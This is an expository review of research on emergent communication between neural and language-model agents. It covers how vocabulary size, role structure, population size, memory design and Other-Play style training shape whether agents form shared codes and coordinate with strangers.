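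Ten symbols could in theory distinguish ten candidates perfectly, so why do the agents need more than 30? A rough calculation helps. These speakers choose the symbol that fits the target better than it fits the other faces in view, and the listener picks the face that fits the symbol best. A symbol therefore works like a ranking, such as "the most smiling face here". The speaker can single out the target if it comes top in at least one ranking. If the V rankings are unrelated, this happens with probability

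1 − (1 − 1/C)^V.

For two symbols and ten candidates, the formula gives 19%. For ten symbols it gives 65%, below the 76% the agents achieved, so they must have learned symbols that complement one another better than random rankings would. For 33 symbols it gives 97%, about where the agents stopped. The formula also roughly fits other sets of pictures on which Toquebiau and colleagues trained ten agents with 100 symbols available.

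| Pictures | Candidates | Symbols in use | Success by the formula | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs | 2 | 4 | 94% | 99.6% |
| Colour patches | 3 | 9 | 97% | 99.1% |
| Everyday scenes | 10 | 33 | 97% | 96.5% |
| Faces | 10 | 36 | 98% | 97.4% |

The agents used about as many symbols for everyday scenes as for faces, even though the scenes are more varied. The number of candidates seems to matter more than the variety of the pictures. But the task alone doesn't determine how many symbols they use. Without the part of training that makes listeners imitate speakers, the agents used about 77 of the 100 symbols for faces instead of 36.

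Agents with fixed roles respond very differently to spare symbols. Suppose each of the five speakers picks a symbol at random for a certain kind of face. With ten symbols, all five choices differ only 30% of the time. With 500 symbols, all five differ 98% of the time, so listeners can learn each speaker's symbols separately and no speaker has to change symbols. In the experiment, conventionality fell with almost every increase in the symbol budget in the table above, while success at the larger budgets stayed above 84%. The number of symbols in use rose from 30 with a budget of 35 to 64 with a budget of 500.

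Toquebiau and colleagues conclude that fixed-role populations need a vocabulary large enough for the task but small enough to force some agreement, and that nobody can work out the right size in advance. With bidirectional agents, the experimenter doesn't have to search for that size. These agents still can't invent symbols as agents in the naming game do, because vocabulary size is built into each network from the start.

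Other agents also leave symbols unused. In *Interpretable agent communication from scratch* (2021), neural agents described photographs from a collection with 1,000 categories. As the budget rose from 512 to 4,096 symbols, the number in use first rose with it, then levelled off at about 2,500. Larger budgets hardly affected success, and smaller ones reduced it only slightly, even with about one symbol per category.

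A population can also stop developing new names too early. *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (2026) had one agent infer a rule from examples and pass it, in symbols, to another agent that never saw the examples. Agents trained by reward developed a few labels, each covering many rules, and the naming stopped improving as the researchers added rules. Neither of the two capacity increases they tried helped. When training used gradients, which indicate how to adjust each part of the network, every rule got its own region in the code. So agents can have too few distinct names even when they have enough symbols.

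### Spare messages for language models

Agents based on language models don't adjust their networks during play, so they can keep a code only by remembering it. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) varied the number of messages and the form of memory. Each pair of agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini and played 200 rounds with a fixed sender and receiver. The eight objects differed in color (red or blue), shape (circle or square) and size (small or large). In each round both agents saw four candidate objects, and afterwards both learned which had been the target.

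Every agent's prompt included its last 20 rounds. Some agents also kept a private notebook of up to 150 words, which they rewrote each round. The table shows success in the last 50 rounds, averaged over eight runs for the smallest budget and three for the others. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The third column shows the chance that a sender choosing messages at random would give each of the eight objects a different one.

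| Messages available | Codes with a different message for each object | Chance of such a code by random assignment | Success with a notebook | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40,320 | 0.2% | 54% | 54% |
| 25 | 44 billion | 29% | 87% | 75% |
| 64 | 178 trillion | 63% | 76% | 58% |

A budget of as many messages as objects worked worst of the three budgets tested, although one line of theory predicts it works best because the agents then have to use every message efficiently. Runs with this budget, eight messages for eight objects, succeeded either at least 66% of the time or at most 56%. If the sender gives two objects the same message early on, only one message is left idle, and both agents have to settle on that one to repair the code. With 25 messages, at least 17 are always free. Unlike two groups that never meet, a pair that plays together benefits from having more possible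 codes because it only needs to find one that works.

Too many messages caused trouble for a different reason. In one run with 64 messages and no notebook, every object shared its usual message with some other object. A sender that picked messages at random would have avoided all such clashes 63% of the time, so the clashes must have come from how the model chose and reused messages. Senders with notebooks also sometimes reassigned messages that already worked, which made the receiver's experience with them useless.

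With 64 messages, agents without notebooks succeeded 52% of the time whether their memory covered 20 rounds or 40. An object fails to appear as the target in 20 rounds about 7% of the time, so an agent with the shorter memory sometimes has no record of it. In 40 rounds that happens only 0.5% of the time, but the longer memory didn't improve success. A pair with notebooks reached 94% with only the last ten rounds in view. These are single runs, but they suggest that the agents had the information they needed and didn't turn it into a stable code.

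The form of the message mattered too. Five symbols give 25 possible two-symbol messages, and three symbols give 27 possible three-symbol messages. Pairs with notebooks succeeded 87% of the time with the shorter messages and 65% with the longer ones. Without notebooks, the figures were 75% and 66%.

Talebirad and colleagues' results show that memory design affected how well agents used a large message budget, but they don't support the stronger conclusion that memory design matters more than channel capacity. The notebook's advantage grew from nothing at 8 messages to 12 points at 25 and 18 points at 64. But increasing the budget from 8 to 25 messages raised notebook users' success rate from 54% to 87%, a larger difference than the 20 points between the best and worst of four kinds of private memory with 27 messages (66% and 46%). The study used one model and only pairs of agents, so it can't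 show whether spare messages would lead a larger group to split into camps, as they did among neural agents with fixed roles.

### Messages made of parts

If a message has several symbols, agents can use a compositional code, in which each position stands for one feature, such as colour in the first place and shape in the second. With two symbols and three positions, the eight objects above have 40,320 one-to-one codes. Only 48 of these are compositional, because there are six ways to match positions to features and two ways to assign the symbols at each position. Two separate groups would therefore be far more likely to agree if both used compositional codes.

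Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) reported in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge ‘Naturally’ in Multi-Agent Dialog* that two neural agents invented more compositional languages when their communication was more tightly restricted. But a compositional code can need longer messages than an arbitrary list of names. *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning* (Resnick, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of five colours and five shapes. A list of 25 names fits into five binary digits, while separate words for colour and shape take three digits each, or six in all. The compositional code takes less memory, because the learner stores ten words instead of 25.

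Resnick and colleagues trained a speaker and a listener to communicate a million combinations of six properties with ten values each. In theory, 20 binary digits are enough, but no run succeeded with 20. Fully compositional codes appeared at 24, which allows four digits for each property. They had also expected very large networks to memorize the combinations instead of finding a compositional code. This happened in a few runs, but they found no network size above which it became usual.

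In *From Grunts to Grammar*, Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained groups of three agents with 4, 8, 16 or 32 symbols. The agents moved around a grid, exchanged one symbol per step and had to pick up the more valuable of two items together. Their success rate with partners was between 97% and 98% with every number of symbols. They usually finished in five or six steps, so even four symbols gave them at least 4⁵ = 1,024 different sequences of messages.

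To detect compositional structure, the researchers measured how closely similarity between messages followed similarity between the situations they described. The score, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.31 with 4 symbols and 0.25 with 32. The researchers call this a notable decline, but the standard deviation for 4 symbols was 0.11, almost twice the difference. They did not compare how alike the three agents' messages were for each number of symbols, so it's unclear whether extra symbols made the messages diverge.

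Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, found that neural agents need many more possible messages than objects in order to learn. In games with at least 625 objects, the smallest number of possible messages with which a pair succeeded averaged 5.9 times the number of objects. Adding more messages beyond that didn't make the agents worse at describing new combinations of familiar features, and they didn't need a compositional code to do this well. But newcomers learned the more compositional codes more easily, even when their networks had a different design from those of the agents that invented the codes.

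## Why can neural agents succeed at a task without sharing one code?

The fixed-role populations that Toquebiau and colleagues trained could succeed without a shared code because the listeners learned to understand each speaker separately. This results from how researchers train neural speakers and listeners.

### How a speaker and a listener learn

A neural speaker gives each symbol a score for the scene in front of it, turns the scores into probabilities and draws a symbol. The listener does the same with the candidate objects, scoring each one against the symbol it received. After every round, an algorithm adjusts each network's parameters slightly to reduce a number called the loss. Toquebiau and colleagues use these losses:

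speaker's loss = −R ln π

listener's loss = −ln p

Here π is the probability the speaker assigned to the symbol it sent, p is the probability the listener assigned to the right object, and R is 1 after a success and 0 after a failure.

Suppose the lamp is red and a speaker gives ka a probability of 60% and mo 40%. It says ka, and the listener presses red. The speaker's loss is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. Training raises the score of ka in proportion to the 40 points between its probability and 100%, and lowers the score of mo by the same amount. If the listener had pressed green, the reward R would be 0 and the speaker would not change. The listener learns in both cases, because it finds out the right answer even after a failure. If the listener had given red a probability of 30%, its loss would be 1.20, and training would raise its score for red in proportion to the missing 70 points.

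So these speakers never learn from a failure that they chose a bad symbol. Toquebiau and colleagues intended this bias, treating the speaker's choice as valid and leaving the listener to interpret it.

### Why fixed roles put no pressure on speakers to agree

Michel, Rita and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication*, worked out what a listener learns if its network is powerful enough and training finds the best solution. On hearing message m, it gives object x the probability

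p(x) Σᵢ πᵢ(m|x) / Σ_y p(y) Σᵢ πᵢ(m|y).

Here p(x) is how often x is the target, and πᵢ(m|x) is the probability that speaker i sends m for x. The sums over i cover all the speakers the listener hears, and the sum over y covers all the objects. This is Bayes' rule applied to the speakers as a group. The listener only needs to know how often speakers have sent each message for each object, not who is speaking.

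Suppose a listener hears two speakers equally often, and the first says ka for red and mo for green. The table shows what happens with three possible codes for the second speaker.

| Second speaker says for red / green | What the best listener makes of ka | Success |
|---|---|---|
| ka / mo | red | 100% |
| zu / pi | red | 100% |
| mo / ka | red or green, equally likely | 50% |

The second speaker gains nothing by adopting the first speaker's words, since zu and pi work just as well. It only has to avoid words that the first speaker uses for something else, which is easy when there are spare symbols. A fixed-role speaker also never hears other speakers, so it can't copy their words.

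A listener has to remember more words if each speaker has its own, but this takes little of a network's capacity. Even the small agents that Toquebiau and colleagues trained on photographs of objects have about 52,000 adjustable parameters each. Each listener had to learn the symbols of only five speakers.

### What changes when every agent also speaks

In the bidirectional populations, each agent has a single network that measures how well a symbol fits an object, and it uses that network both to speak and to listen. If an agent hears symbol 71 for a smiling face, training strengthens the link between the two, so the agent becomes more likely to use 71 for a smiling face when it speaks.

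Toquebiau and colleagues strengthened this effect by adding an imitation loss for the listener, −ln q, where q is the probability that the listener, as speaker, would have sent the same symbol. They gave this loss a weight of 0.2 and the listener's prediction loss a weight of 1. The table shows the results for ten agents after two million rounds, with ten faces per scene and 100 symbols.

| Weight of imitation | Bidirectional: success | Bidirectional: conventionality | Fixed roles: success | Fixed roles: conventionality |
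|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.6% | 68.4% | 88.5% | 13.8% |
| 0.2 | 97.4% | 82.7% | 86.1% | 18.9% |
| 1 | 89.3% | 87.3% | 76.6% | 33.8% |

Conventionality was 82.7% for bidirectional agents that imitate and 13.8% for agents with fixed roles that don't. The fixed-role figure varies between experiments, and was 18.5% in the symbol-budget experiment with 100 symbols. Most of the gap comes from letting agents play both roles, since bidirectional agents reach 68.4% without imitation. With the other three sets of pictures, conventionality was 82% to 94% for bidirectional agents that imitate and 2% to 10% for agents with fixed roles.

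The fixed-role populations had low conventionality even after they learned the task. When Toquebiau and colleagues trained both kinds of population until 95% of rounds succeeded, conventionality was 74% for the bidirectional agents and 16% for the fixed-role agents. But the bidirectional agents needed about 500,000 rounds to reach that success rate, and the fixed-role agents needed about 20 million.

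The table also shows that more imitation makes agents speak more alike but succeed less often. The effect was most extreme in a version where speakers ignored the other faces in the scene and chose the symbol that best fitted the target. Whenever these agents imitated one another, they all ended up using a single symbol for everything, and their success fell to chance.

A shared code helps newcomers. Toquebiau and colleagues trained populations of 100 agents on colour patches, with different weights on imitation, until they reached 95% success, then added a new listener to each. The newcomer needed about 10,000 rounds to reach the same level in populations without imitation and fewer than 5,000 in those with an imitation weight of 1. This may be partly because there were fewer symbols to learn. In populations of ten, agents used about nine symbols for the patches with imitation and about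 twenty without it. The experiment can't separate the effect of agreement from that of a smaller vocabulary.

The timing of updates also matters. Researchers usually have two agents play a batch of 32 to 1,024 rounds and then update each network once, using the average result. Toquebiau and colleagues trained 100 agents on faces for 10 million rounds, without batches and with batches of 10, 100 and 500. Both success and conventionality fell as the batches grew, although the researchers had tuned the size of the updates for each batch size. With batches of 500, each agent updated only about 400 times, compared with 200,000 times without batches. It also played 500 rounds in a row with the same partner, so it could adapt to that partner alone.

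To find out which of these was responsible, the researchers kept partners together for equally long stretches but updated them after every round. Success still fell as the stretches grew longer, which shows that changing partners often helps in itself. But for stretches shorter than 500 rounds, the agents updated every round did better than the batched ones, so frequent updates help too.

Agreement didn't weaken in larger populations. After an average of 100,000 rounds per agent on photographs of objects, conventionality was 91.2% with 10 agents, 91.6% with 100 and 92.0% with 1,000. Success fell slightly, from 99.0% to 97.4% and 95.9%. Larger populations took longer to agree but seemed to level off at about the same values. This was an easy test, though, because the agents had little to agree on. Each scene had only two objects, and the populations of ten used about four symbols.

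### Two agents that each fail with their own copy

Alternating between speaking and listening doesn't guarantee that an agent understands its own signals. In a foraging game designed by Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues, both partners send and receive symbols from a set of four, and each sees the value of only one of the two items. Unlike the agents that Toquebiau and colleagues trained, these agents learn to interpret incoming symbols separately from learning to choose outgoing ones. Piriyajitakonkij's team trained them in three ways.

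| Training | Success with partners | Success with own copy | Similarity of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, with each other | 98.7% | 6.5% | 0.22 |
| Two agents, with each other and with themselves | 96.8% | 96.8% | 0.60 |
| Three agents, with one another | 97.7% | 94.4% | 0.53 |

The last column shows how similar two agents' messages are in the same situation, with 1 meaning identical. Each agent in the first row had learned the other's code but not its own, as hybrid agents do in the lamp game. Adding a third agent, or having each agent practice against itself, almost removed the problem.

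The lamp game with two syllables shows why a third agent matters. Suppose A, B and C all understand one another perfectly. With only two syllables, B can interpret ka in just one way, so A and C must speak alike for B to understand both. For the same reason, A and B must speak alike for C to understand both. All three therefore speak the same code, and since A understands B, A would also understand itself. If only A and B play, each has to understand the other, but nothing links what A says to what A understands.

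Kondylidis and colleagues tested this in their version of the lamp game. They ran each design 1,000 times, with 10,000 rounds to learn and another 10,000 after a change in which agents could meet. Agents earned 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and the table shows these rewards as success rates.

| Who meets at first | Success | Successes or failures in which the receiver did not do what the sender meant | Change | Success at the end |
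|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 100% | 51% | a third agent joins | 90% |
| Three agents, all pairs | 99.5% | 2% | a fourth agent joins | 99.5% |
| Three agents, two of whom never meet | 99.5% | 50% | all pairs meet | 86% |
| Four agents, in two groups that play only each other | about 100% | about half | all pairs meet | 84% |

When two agents played, the sender's intention was always met in about 40% of runs and never met in another 40%. In the runs where it was never met, every time the agents succeeded, the receiver had misunderstood the sender.

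Four agents that played only across groups did no better than two, so adding agents doesn't help by itself. The two agents in a group must both be understood by the same partners, so they come to speak alike. But each understands only the other group's code, so they fail when they play each other. If half the populations have this problem and no agent changes, success should fall to about 83%, because one pair in three fails in those populations. The last two rows are close to that. The populations that gained a newcomer recovered a little more.

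The agents might have recovered further under a different learning rule. They added up the rewards for each use of a signal without discounting older ones, and they stopped making random choices after 5,000 rounds, so by the time their partners changed they were unlikely to try anything new.

Kondylidis and colleagues conclude that shared interpretation requires at least three agents and that every agent must be able to meet every other. They suggest adding a third agent to any pair that needs a shared code and removing it later. In the lamp game with two syllables, however, not every agent needs to meet every other. If five agents form a ring and each meets only its two neighbours, they can all succeed only by sharing one code, because agents two places apart have to speak alike and steps of two places reach the whole ring. In a ring of four, those steps reach only half the agents, so neighbours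 can keep opposite codes.

### The theorems and what they assume

Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues offer a more general argument. Let S(A, B) be the similarity of two agents' messages, and say that two agents do well together if their average reward is within a small fraction ε of the best possible. Let δ(C, A) be the lowest similarity to A that an agent can have and still do well with C. Their first theorem covers any three agents that all do well in pairs:

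S(A, B) ≥ δ(C, A).

The proof is short. If B were less similar to A than this threshold, B couldn't do well with C, but we have assumed that it does. The second theorem covers two agents that do well both with each other and with their own copies:

S(A, B) ≥ the larger of δ(A, A) and δ(B, B).

The same reasoning applies with A in place of C. A does well with itself and with B, so B can't be too different from A.

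Both theorems follow directly from the definition of δ, so they are informative only if δ is high. To get a high δ, the researchers assume that if C does well with A, it will do worse with other partners the less their messages resemble A's. This rules out agents that can understand two codes. If A and B use different syllables and all three agents understand all of them, every pair succeeds although A and B never use the same word. The threshold δ is then 0, and the theorem guarantees only that the similarity is at least 0.

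The assumption is also too strict as written. If C does well with both A and B, it has to do better with A than with B when A is the standard, and better with B than with A when B is the standard, which is a contradiction. A looser version, in which reward tends to fall as similarity falls, avoids this problem. The looser version is plausible when symbols are scarce or agents can't remember many codes.

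The experiments only partly fit the looser version, since a similarity of 0.53 among three agents is much higher than 0.22 but well short of 1. The agents exchange several symbols in each game, so they can understand one another without sending identical sequences.

The researchers also trained 15 agents in a ring, where each played only with its two neighbours. If the agents also played with themselves, the similarity of two agents' messages and their success together declined gradually with distance along the ring, as in a chain of dialects. Without self-play, an agent's messages could be more like those of an agent it had never met than those of its own neighbour. We should expect this if neighbours learn to understand each other without speaking alike. Because 15 is odd, two codes can't alternate perfectly around the ring, so some agents must have understood more than one code or made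 mistakes.

### Do larger populations develop better codes?

Larger communities of people tend to have languages with simpler, more regular grammars, so researchers expected larger populations of neural agents to develop better codes. They have judged the codes in several ways, including how alike the speakers are, how compositional the messages are and how well agents describe new objects.

The first results, around 2019, were mixed but encouraging. Fitzgerald (2019), in *To Populate Is To Regulate*, compared populations of two, six and ten agents that named pictures of geometric shapes. Fitzgerald then paired speakers and listeners from separate populations, kept the parts of their networks that process pictures, and had them learn to communicate again from scratch about new pictures. Agents from populations of six and ten learned faster and did better than agents from populations of two,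 but those from populations of six did better than those from populations of ten. The test covered only four pairs per population size, and it measured how well the agents processed pictures, not how similar their codes were.

*On the Role of Population Heterogeneity in Emergent Communication* (Rita, Strub and colleagues, 2022) reviews the other early work. Olivier Tieleman and colleagues found a small but consistent gain from larger populations, although their agents exchanged lists of continuous numbers instead of symbols. Michael Cogswell and colleagues found slightly more compositional codes in a few settings. Graesser and colleagues found no link between population size and success or learning speed.

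In *Emergent Communication at Scale* (2022), Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues scaled up earlier experiments to populations of up to 100 agents and large collections of photographs. They found "little to no systematic benefit" from larger populations, but got better results by having speakers vote on messages or imitate one another.

Michel and colleagues explain why population size alone should make no difference. If every listener hears every speaker, all the listeners converge on the same ideal listener, the one given by Bayes' rule above. The speakers together then act like a single speaker that uses many synonyms. The training objective has the same form for one pair as for a hundred, so any effect of size must come from something else, such as the difficulty of learning so many synonyms.

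Rita and colleagues suspected the populations were too uniform. Their agents described objects with four properties, each with four possible values, in messages of up to ten symbols. When all agents learned at the same speed, larger populations didn't have more similar speakers or more compositional codes, and were slightly worse at describing new objects. The researchers then varied how often each agent's network was updated after a round. With two speakers and two listeners, codes were better on every measure when the speakers learned much faster than the listeners. A slow listener hardly changes while the speakers adapt to it, so both speakers look for the few messages this listener already understands best. Fast listeners have the opposite effect because they learn whatever the speakers happen to say.

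Population size began to matter when Rita and colleagues gave each agent a random learning speed. As populations grew from 2 speakers and 2 listeners to 20 of each, the similarity between speakers rose from a low value to nearly the maximum, the measure of compositional structure rose by 22%, and results varied less between runs. But the large populations never did better than two speakers and two listeners with the best combination of speeds. Size may have helped mainly because a larger population is more likely to include a very slow listener or a very fast speaker.

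Michel and colleagues took a more direct approach by limiting how far listeners adapt. They treated each speaker and listener pair as a single agent and trained the listener only on its own speaker's messages. Speakers still earned rewards when other agents' listeners understood them. In the example with two speakers, the one that says zu and pi would fail with the other agent's listener, which has learned only ka and mo, so it would earn more by switching to words that listener understands.

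Researchers trained 20 agents in a ring, each with its two neighbours, and then paired agents that had never trained together to test whether a common code had spread. The objects were either photographs or lists of four properties.

| Listener learns from | Photographs: trained partners | Photographs: new partners | Property lists: trained partners | Property lists: new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
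| Every speaker it meets | 97.1% | 5.4% | 99.9% | 7.8% |
| Its own speaker only | 99.8% | 96.2% | 99.8% | 40.4% |

Agents understood the partners they had trained with about equally well under both methods. With the ordinary method, understanding fell close to zero between agents only two places apart on the ring. With the new method, it was still about 95% between agents on opposite sides. Even so, the new partners' messages for the photographs had a similarity of only 0.37, compared with 0.22 under the ordinary method, so the agents understood one another without using identical messages. The new method worked much less well on the property lists, where results varied widely between pairs.

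Limiting adaptation also made population size matter. With the ordinary method, messages scored about 30 out of 100 for compositional structure whether the population had 3 agents or 20, all of which could meet. With the new method, populations of 20 scored about 10 points higher than populations of 5. When Michel and colleagues let listeners learn from other speakers in just a tenth of cases, the score dropped, and it kept falling as that share rose.

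Neither slow listeners nor listeners that hear only their own speaker can learn every speaker's private code, so the speakers have to adjust. Both studies trained on batches of 1,024 rounds, which may itself have hindered agreement, given how much batching hurt the bidirectional agents.

Population size also has a different effect when agents play both roles. Kim and Oh, whose agents had fixed roles, found that speakers became less alike in larger populations. In the foraging game, agents became much more alike when the population grew from two to three, after which the similarity rose slowly and levelled off. Compositional structure stopped rising at about six agents without self-play and at 12 to 15 with it, although with self-play a population of two scored highest of all.

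People seem to respond to group size more consistently. Galke, Ram and Raviv (2022), in *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution*, describe a 2019 experiment led by Limor Raviv in which groups of four to eight people invented names for pictures and took turns as speaker and listener. Larger groups created more systematic languages. The usual explanation is that a person with three partners may remember how each one names things, but with seven it's easier to settle on rules that everyone can follow.

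Galke and colleagues suggested that neural agents lacked two things that people have, a limited memory and the habit of both speaking and listening. The later experiments with bidirectional agents support the second suggestion, but only for agreement. Toquebiau and colleagues' agents send only one symbol at a time, so we can't tell from them whether larger groups would also build more systematic messages. The first suggestion is harder to test. Galke and Raviv point out that researchers can't just shrink the networks until they run out of memory, because networks learn well only when they have many more parameters than the task strictly requires.

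## Can populations that never met understand each other?

As with ka and mo in the lamp game, renaming a code's symbols doesn't affect success inside a population as long as everybody adopts the new names. Because of this symbol symmetry, training doesn't favor a code over its renamed versions, so each population settles on a version by chance. Their codes match half the time with two syllables, but hardly ever with many symbols.

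Groups that come into contact can learn each other's words, but agents that have never met and must succeed at the first attempt have no time to do so. Researchers call this problem zero-shot coordination. The agents' designers are allowed to agree in advance on a training method, but not on a code.

### Training for unknown partners

Agents that rely on conventions private to their training run do much worse in cross-play, where they are paired with agents from other runs, than with the partners they trained with. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured the gap in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own and give each other hints about colour or number. Out of a possible 25 points, agents averaged 23.97 with their training partners and 2.52 with agents from other runs. In one mismatched pair,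 an agent hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, has each agent practise with a copy of itself whose labels the program shuffles at random. In Hanabi, a card that one player sees as blue may look red to the other. An agent can't profit from a private rule such as "a blue hint means play" if its partner may receive the hint as red. Ordinary training maximizes J(π₁, π₂), the average reward when the partners use strategies π₁ and π₂. Other-Play maximizes

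the average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂)),

where φ is a relabelling that leaves the rules and rewards of the game unchanged, and φ(π₂) is the partner's strategy after that relabelling.

Suppose two strangers each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and get 1. When they are paired with strangers trained the same way, they match about one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. Other-Play treats the nine levers as interchangeable, so its agents learn to pull the 0.9 lever, which every stranger can identify.

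In Hanabi, Other-Play raised agents' average score with partners they had not trained with from 2.52 to 15.32. Training agents to predict which of their own cards they could play instead gave 17.65, and combining the two methods gave 22.07. Scores with training partners stayed near 24 throughout. Twenty members of a board-game club averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a leading agent trained in the ordinary way.

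### Why free signals stay meaningless

A Hanabi hint picks out real cards, so it remains useful after Other-Play has removed private conventions. A syllable in the lamp game has no meaning apart from convention. Suppose the sender says ka with probability p when the lamp is red and q when it is green, and the receiver presses red with probability r on hearing ka and t on hearing mo. With a fair lamp, they succeed with probability

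1/2 + (p − q)(r − t)/2.

Other-Play swaps the syllables for one player in half of the games. If that player is the receiver, r and t change places, and the chance of success becomes

1/2 − (p − q)(r − t)/2.

The average is 1/2 whatever the four probabilities are. Agents with a perfect code win every ordinary game and lose every swapped one, so they do no better than agents that choose syllables at random. Other-Play agents therefore have no incentive to give the syllables any meaning.

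If separate runs are equally likely to produce either code, wins and losses also cancel between agents whose populations never met, regardless of population size or how long the agents practise.

In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) gave agents a bonus for varying their choices, which can make separate runs compatible without first listing the game's symmetries. They proved that, in an idealized model of training, a large enough bonus leads every run to the same strategy, which no symmetry of the game can change. In Hanabi, their agents did almost as well with strangers as with training partners. In the lamp game, however, a sender whose strategy stays the same when ka and mo swap must say both equally often for each colour, so every run would agree on a strategy that communicates nothing. Forkel and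 colleagues warn that the common strategy can be very poor, and found this in another game, Yokai.

### Giving strangers something to go on

Free syllables can acquire the same meaning in separate runs if something outside the code distinguishes them. Suppose saying ka carries a penalty of 0.1 and saying mo carries a penalty of 0.3. The table shows the average penalty per round for each code.

| Code | Lamp red half the time | Lamp red two thirds of the time |
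|---|---|---|
| ka for red, mo for green | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| mo for red, ka for green | 0.20 | 0.23 |

When one syllable takes less effort to say than the other but the lamp shows both colours equally often, the two ways of matching syllables to colours are equally good. If the lamp shows red more often, the best code uses the easier syllable for red, and agents that have never met can each work this out alone.

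Bullard, Kiela and colleagues tested both conditions in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021). A sender conveyed one of five goals by choosing among 17 movements, some of which used more energy than others. The table shows how well agents trained with the researchers' method communicated with strangers.

| | Goals equally common | Some goals more common |
|---|---|---|
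| Always guessing the commonest goal | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Free movements | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Movements that cost energy | 0.20 | 0.93 |

Only the combination of costs and unequal goals worked. The score of 0.27 measures the probability the agents gave to the right goal. It is lower than they could have earned by always guessing the most common goal, because they spread their probability over several goals.

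The agents also had to ignore differences that didn't matter. One movement had the lowest cost, and the other 16 formed four sets of four, with equal costs within each set. Under ordinary training, agents gave different meanings to movements of equal cost, and scored 0.95 with their training partners but 0.24 with strangers. Other-Play scored 0.93 with both when Bullard and colleagues specified which movements were equivalent. Their own method matched that score without being given the equivalences. It trains several runs, looks for relabellings that turn one run's strategy into another's, and uses them for Other-Play. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, extended this idea to relabellings that preserve the reward of the best strategies but can change how the game unfolds. Agents trained with this wider set coordinated better with strangers than agents trained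 only with exact symmetries.

Sometimes the options give partners no way to settle on the same one, so they need a cue during the game. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, had two agents try to pick the same card out of five, with the colours and positions shuffled separately for each. Other-Play prevents a rule such as "always take the green card", but it gives the agents no other way to choose. Benintendi and colleagues therefore showed each agent where its partner's network was focusing, translated into the agent's own arrangement of the cards. Agents trained to use this cue did better with strangers than agents trained with the other methods tested, in the card game and two harder games. Strangers could use the cue without learning what each signal meant because the software marked the partner's focus directly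 on the cards.

### Drawing for strangers

A drawing can also indicate an object without prior agreement, if it looks like the object. In *Drawing with Strangers*, Kim (2026) replaced the symbols of the referential game with sketches of 20 straight strokes. The sender saw a picture, such as a handwritten 7, and drew a sketch. The receiver saw the sketch and ten candidate pictures, one from each class, and had to choose the one in the same class as the sender's picture. This was usually a different picture, such as another handwritten 7. A random guess succeeds 10% of the time.

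For each group size, Kim trained 16 groups that never interacted, and every agent learned both to draw and to interpret. Training stopped when a group reached a fixed success rate among its own members, so that groups of all sizes communicated about equally well internally. Kim then tested senders from each group with receivers from every other group, for a total of 240 sender-receiver pairings of groups at each size.

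| Pictures | Success within a group | Strangers, groups of one | Strangers, largest groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.95 | 0.229 | 0.898 (groups of 256) |
| Natural images | 0.60 | 0.157 | 0.460 (groups of 64) |

Agents trained in larger groups communicated better with strangers. On digits, agents trained alone, communicating only with themselves, kept 15% of their improvement over chance when they played with strangers, while agents from the largest groups kept 94%. On natural images, the share rose from 11% to 72%. The median for the largest digit groups was 97.4%, so a minority of badly matched pairs must have pulled the average down. The same was true on photographs of faces, and when Kim changed the number of strokes, the number of candidates or the success rate at which training stopped. Giving individual agents larger networks brought no comparable gain.

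The reward doesn't depend on whether a sketch resembles its object. The receiver uses separate networks to process sketches and candidate pictures, so it could learn to interpret any consistent pattern of strokes. To test whether the sketches came to resemble their objects anyway, Kim generated reference sketches by making strokes match each picture as closely as possible, without any communication. The larger the group, the closer its sketches were to these references, both pixel by pixel and in general visual similarity. Agents whose sketches were closer to the references also did better with strangers, with correlations between −0.50 and −0.74 between distance from the reference and success with strangers.

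These correlations combine agents from groups of different sizes, so other effects of group size could explain some of the association. Kim didn't test whether strangers would understand a small group that was forced to draw realistically. Even in the largest groups, the sketches still looked highly abstract to people. The networks all had the same design, and the sketches may resemble the pictures more in features the networks use than in features people use.

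As groups grew, drawings of the same picture became less alike within a group and more alike between groups. In the largest groups, variation within and between groups was nearly equal. Kim argues that varied partners stop agents from relying on one another's quirks. The number of training rounds needed grew only in proportion to group size, while the number of possible pairs grew with its square, which suggests that agents weren't learning a separate code for each partner.

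Success with strangers rose much more slowly when one receiver played with many senders, or one sender with many receivers, than in groups where everyone played with everyone. Kim's explanation is that the others can all adapt to the single agent's peculiarities. With many agents on both sides, senders have to draw for varied receivers, and receivers learn to interpret varied drawings.

Larger groups helped here because some drawings were easier than others for separate groups to arrive at. With interchangeable symbols, average success between groups would stay at 10% however many agents each group had. Hu and colleagues also trained populations on Hanabi, and their agents still did badly with partners they had not trained with.

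### Codes that only their own run can use

Separately trained pairs of agents may differ in more than which symbol stands for which meaning. Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, simulated an aerial observer that can see which of four sectors contains a goal and a ground vehicle that must drive there. At each step the observer sends one of four symbols. They trained 25 pairs separately, then tested all 600 combinations of an observer from one run and a vehicle from another. Agents trained together succeeded 98.0% of the time, and agents from different runs succeeded 14.4% of the time.

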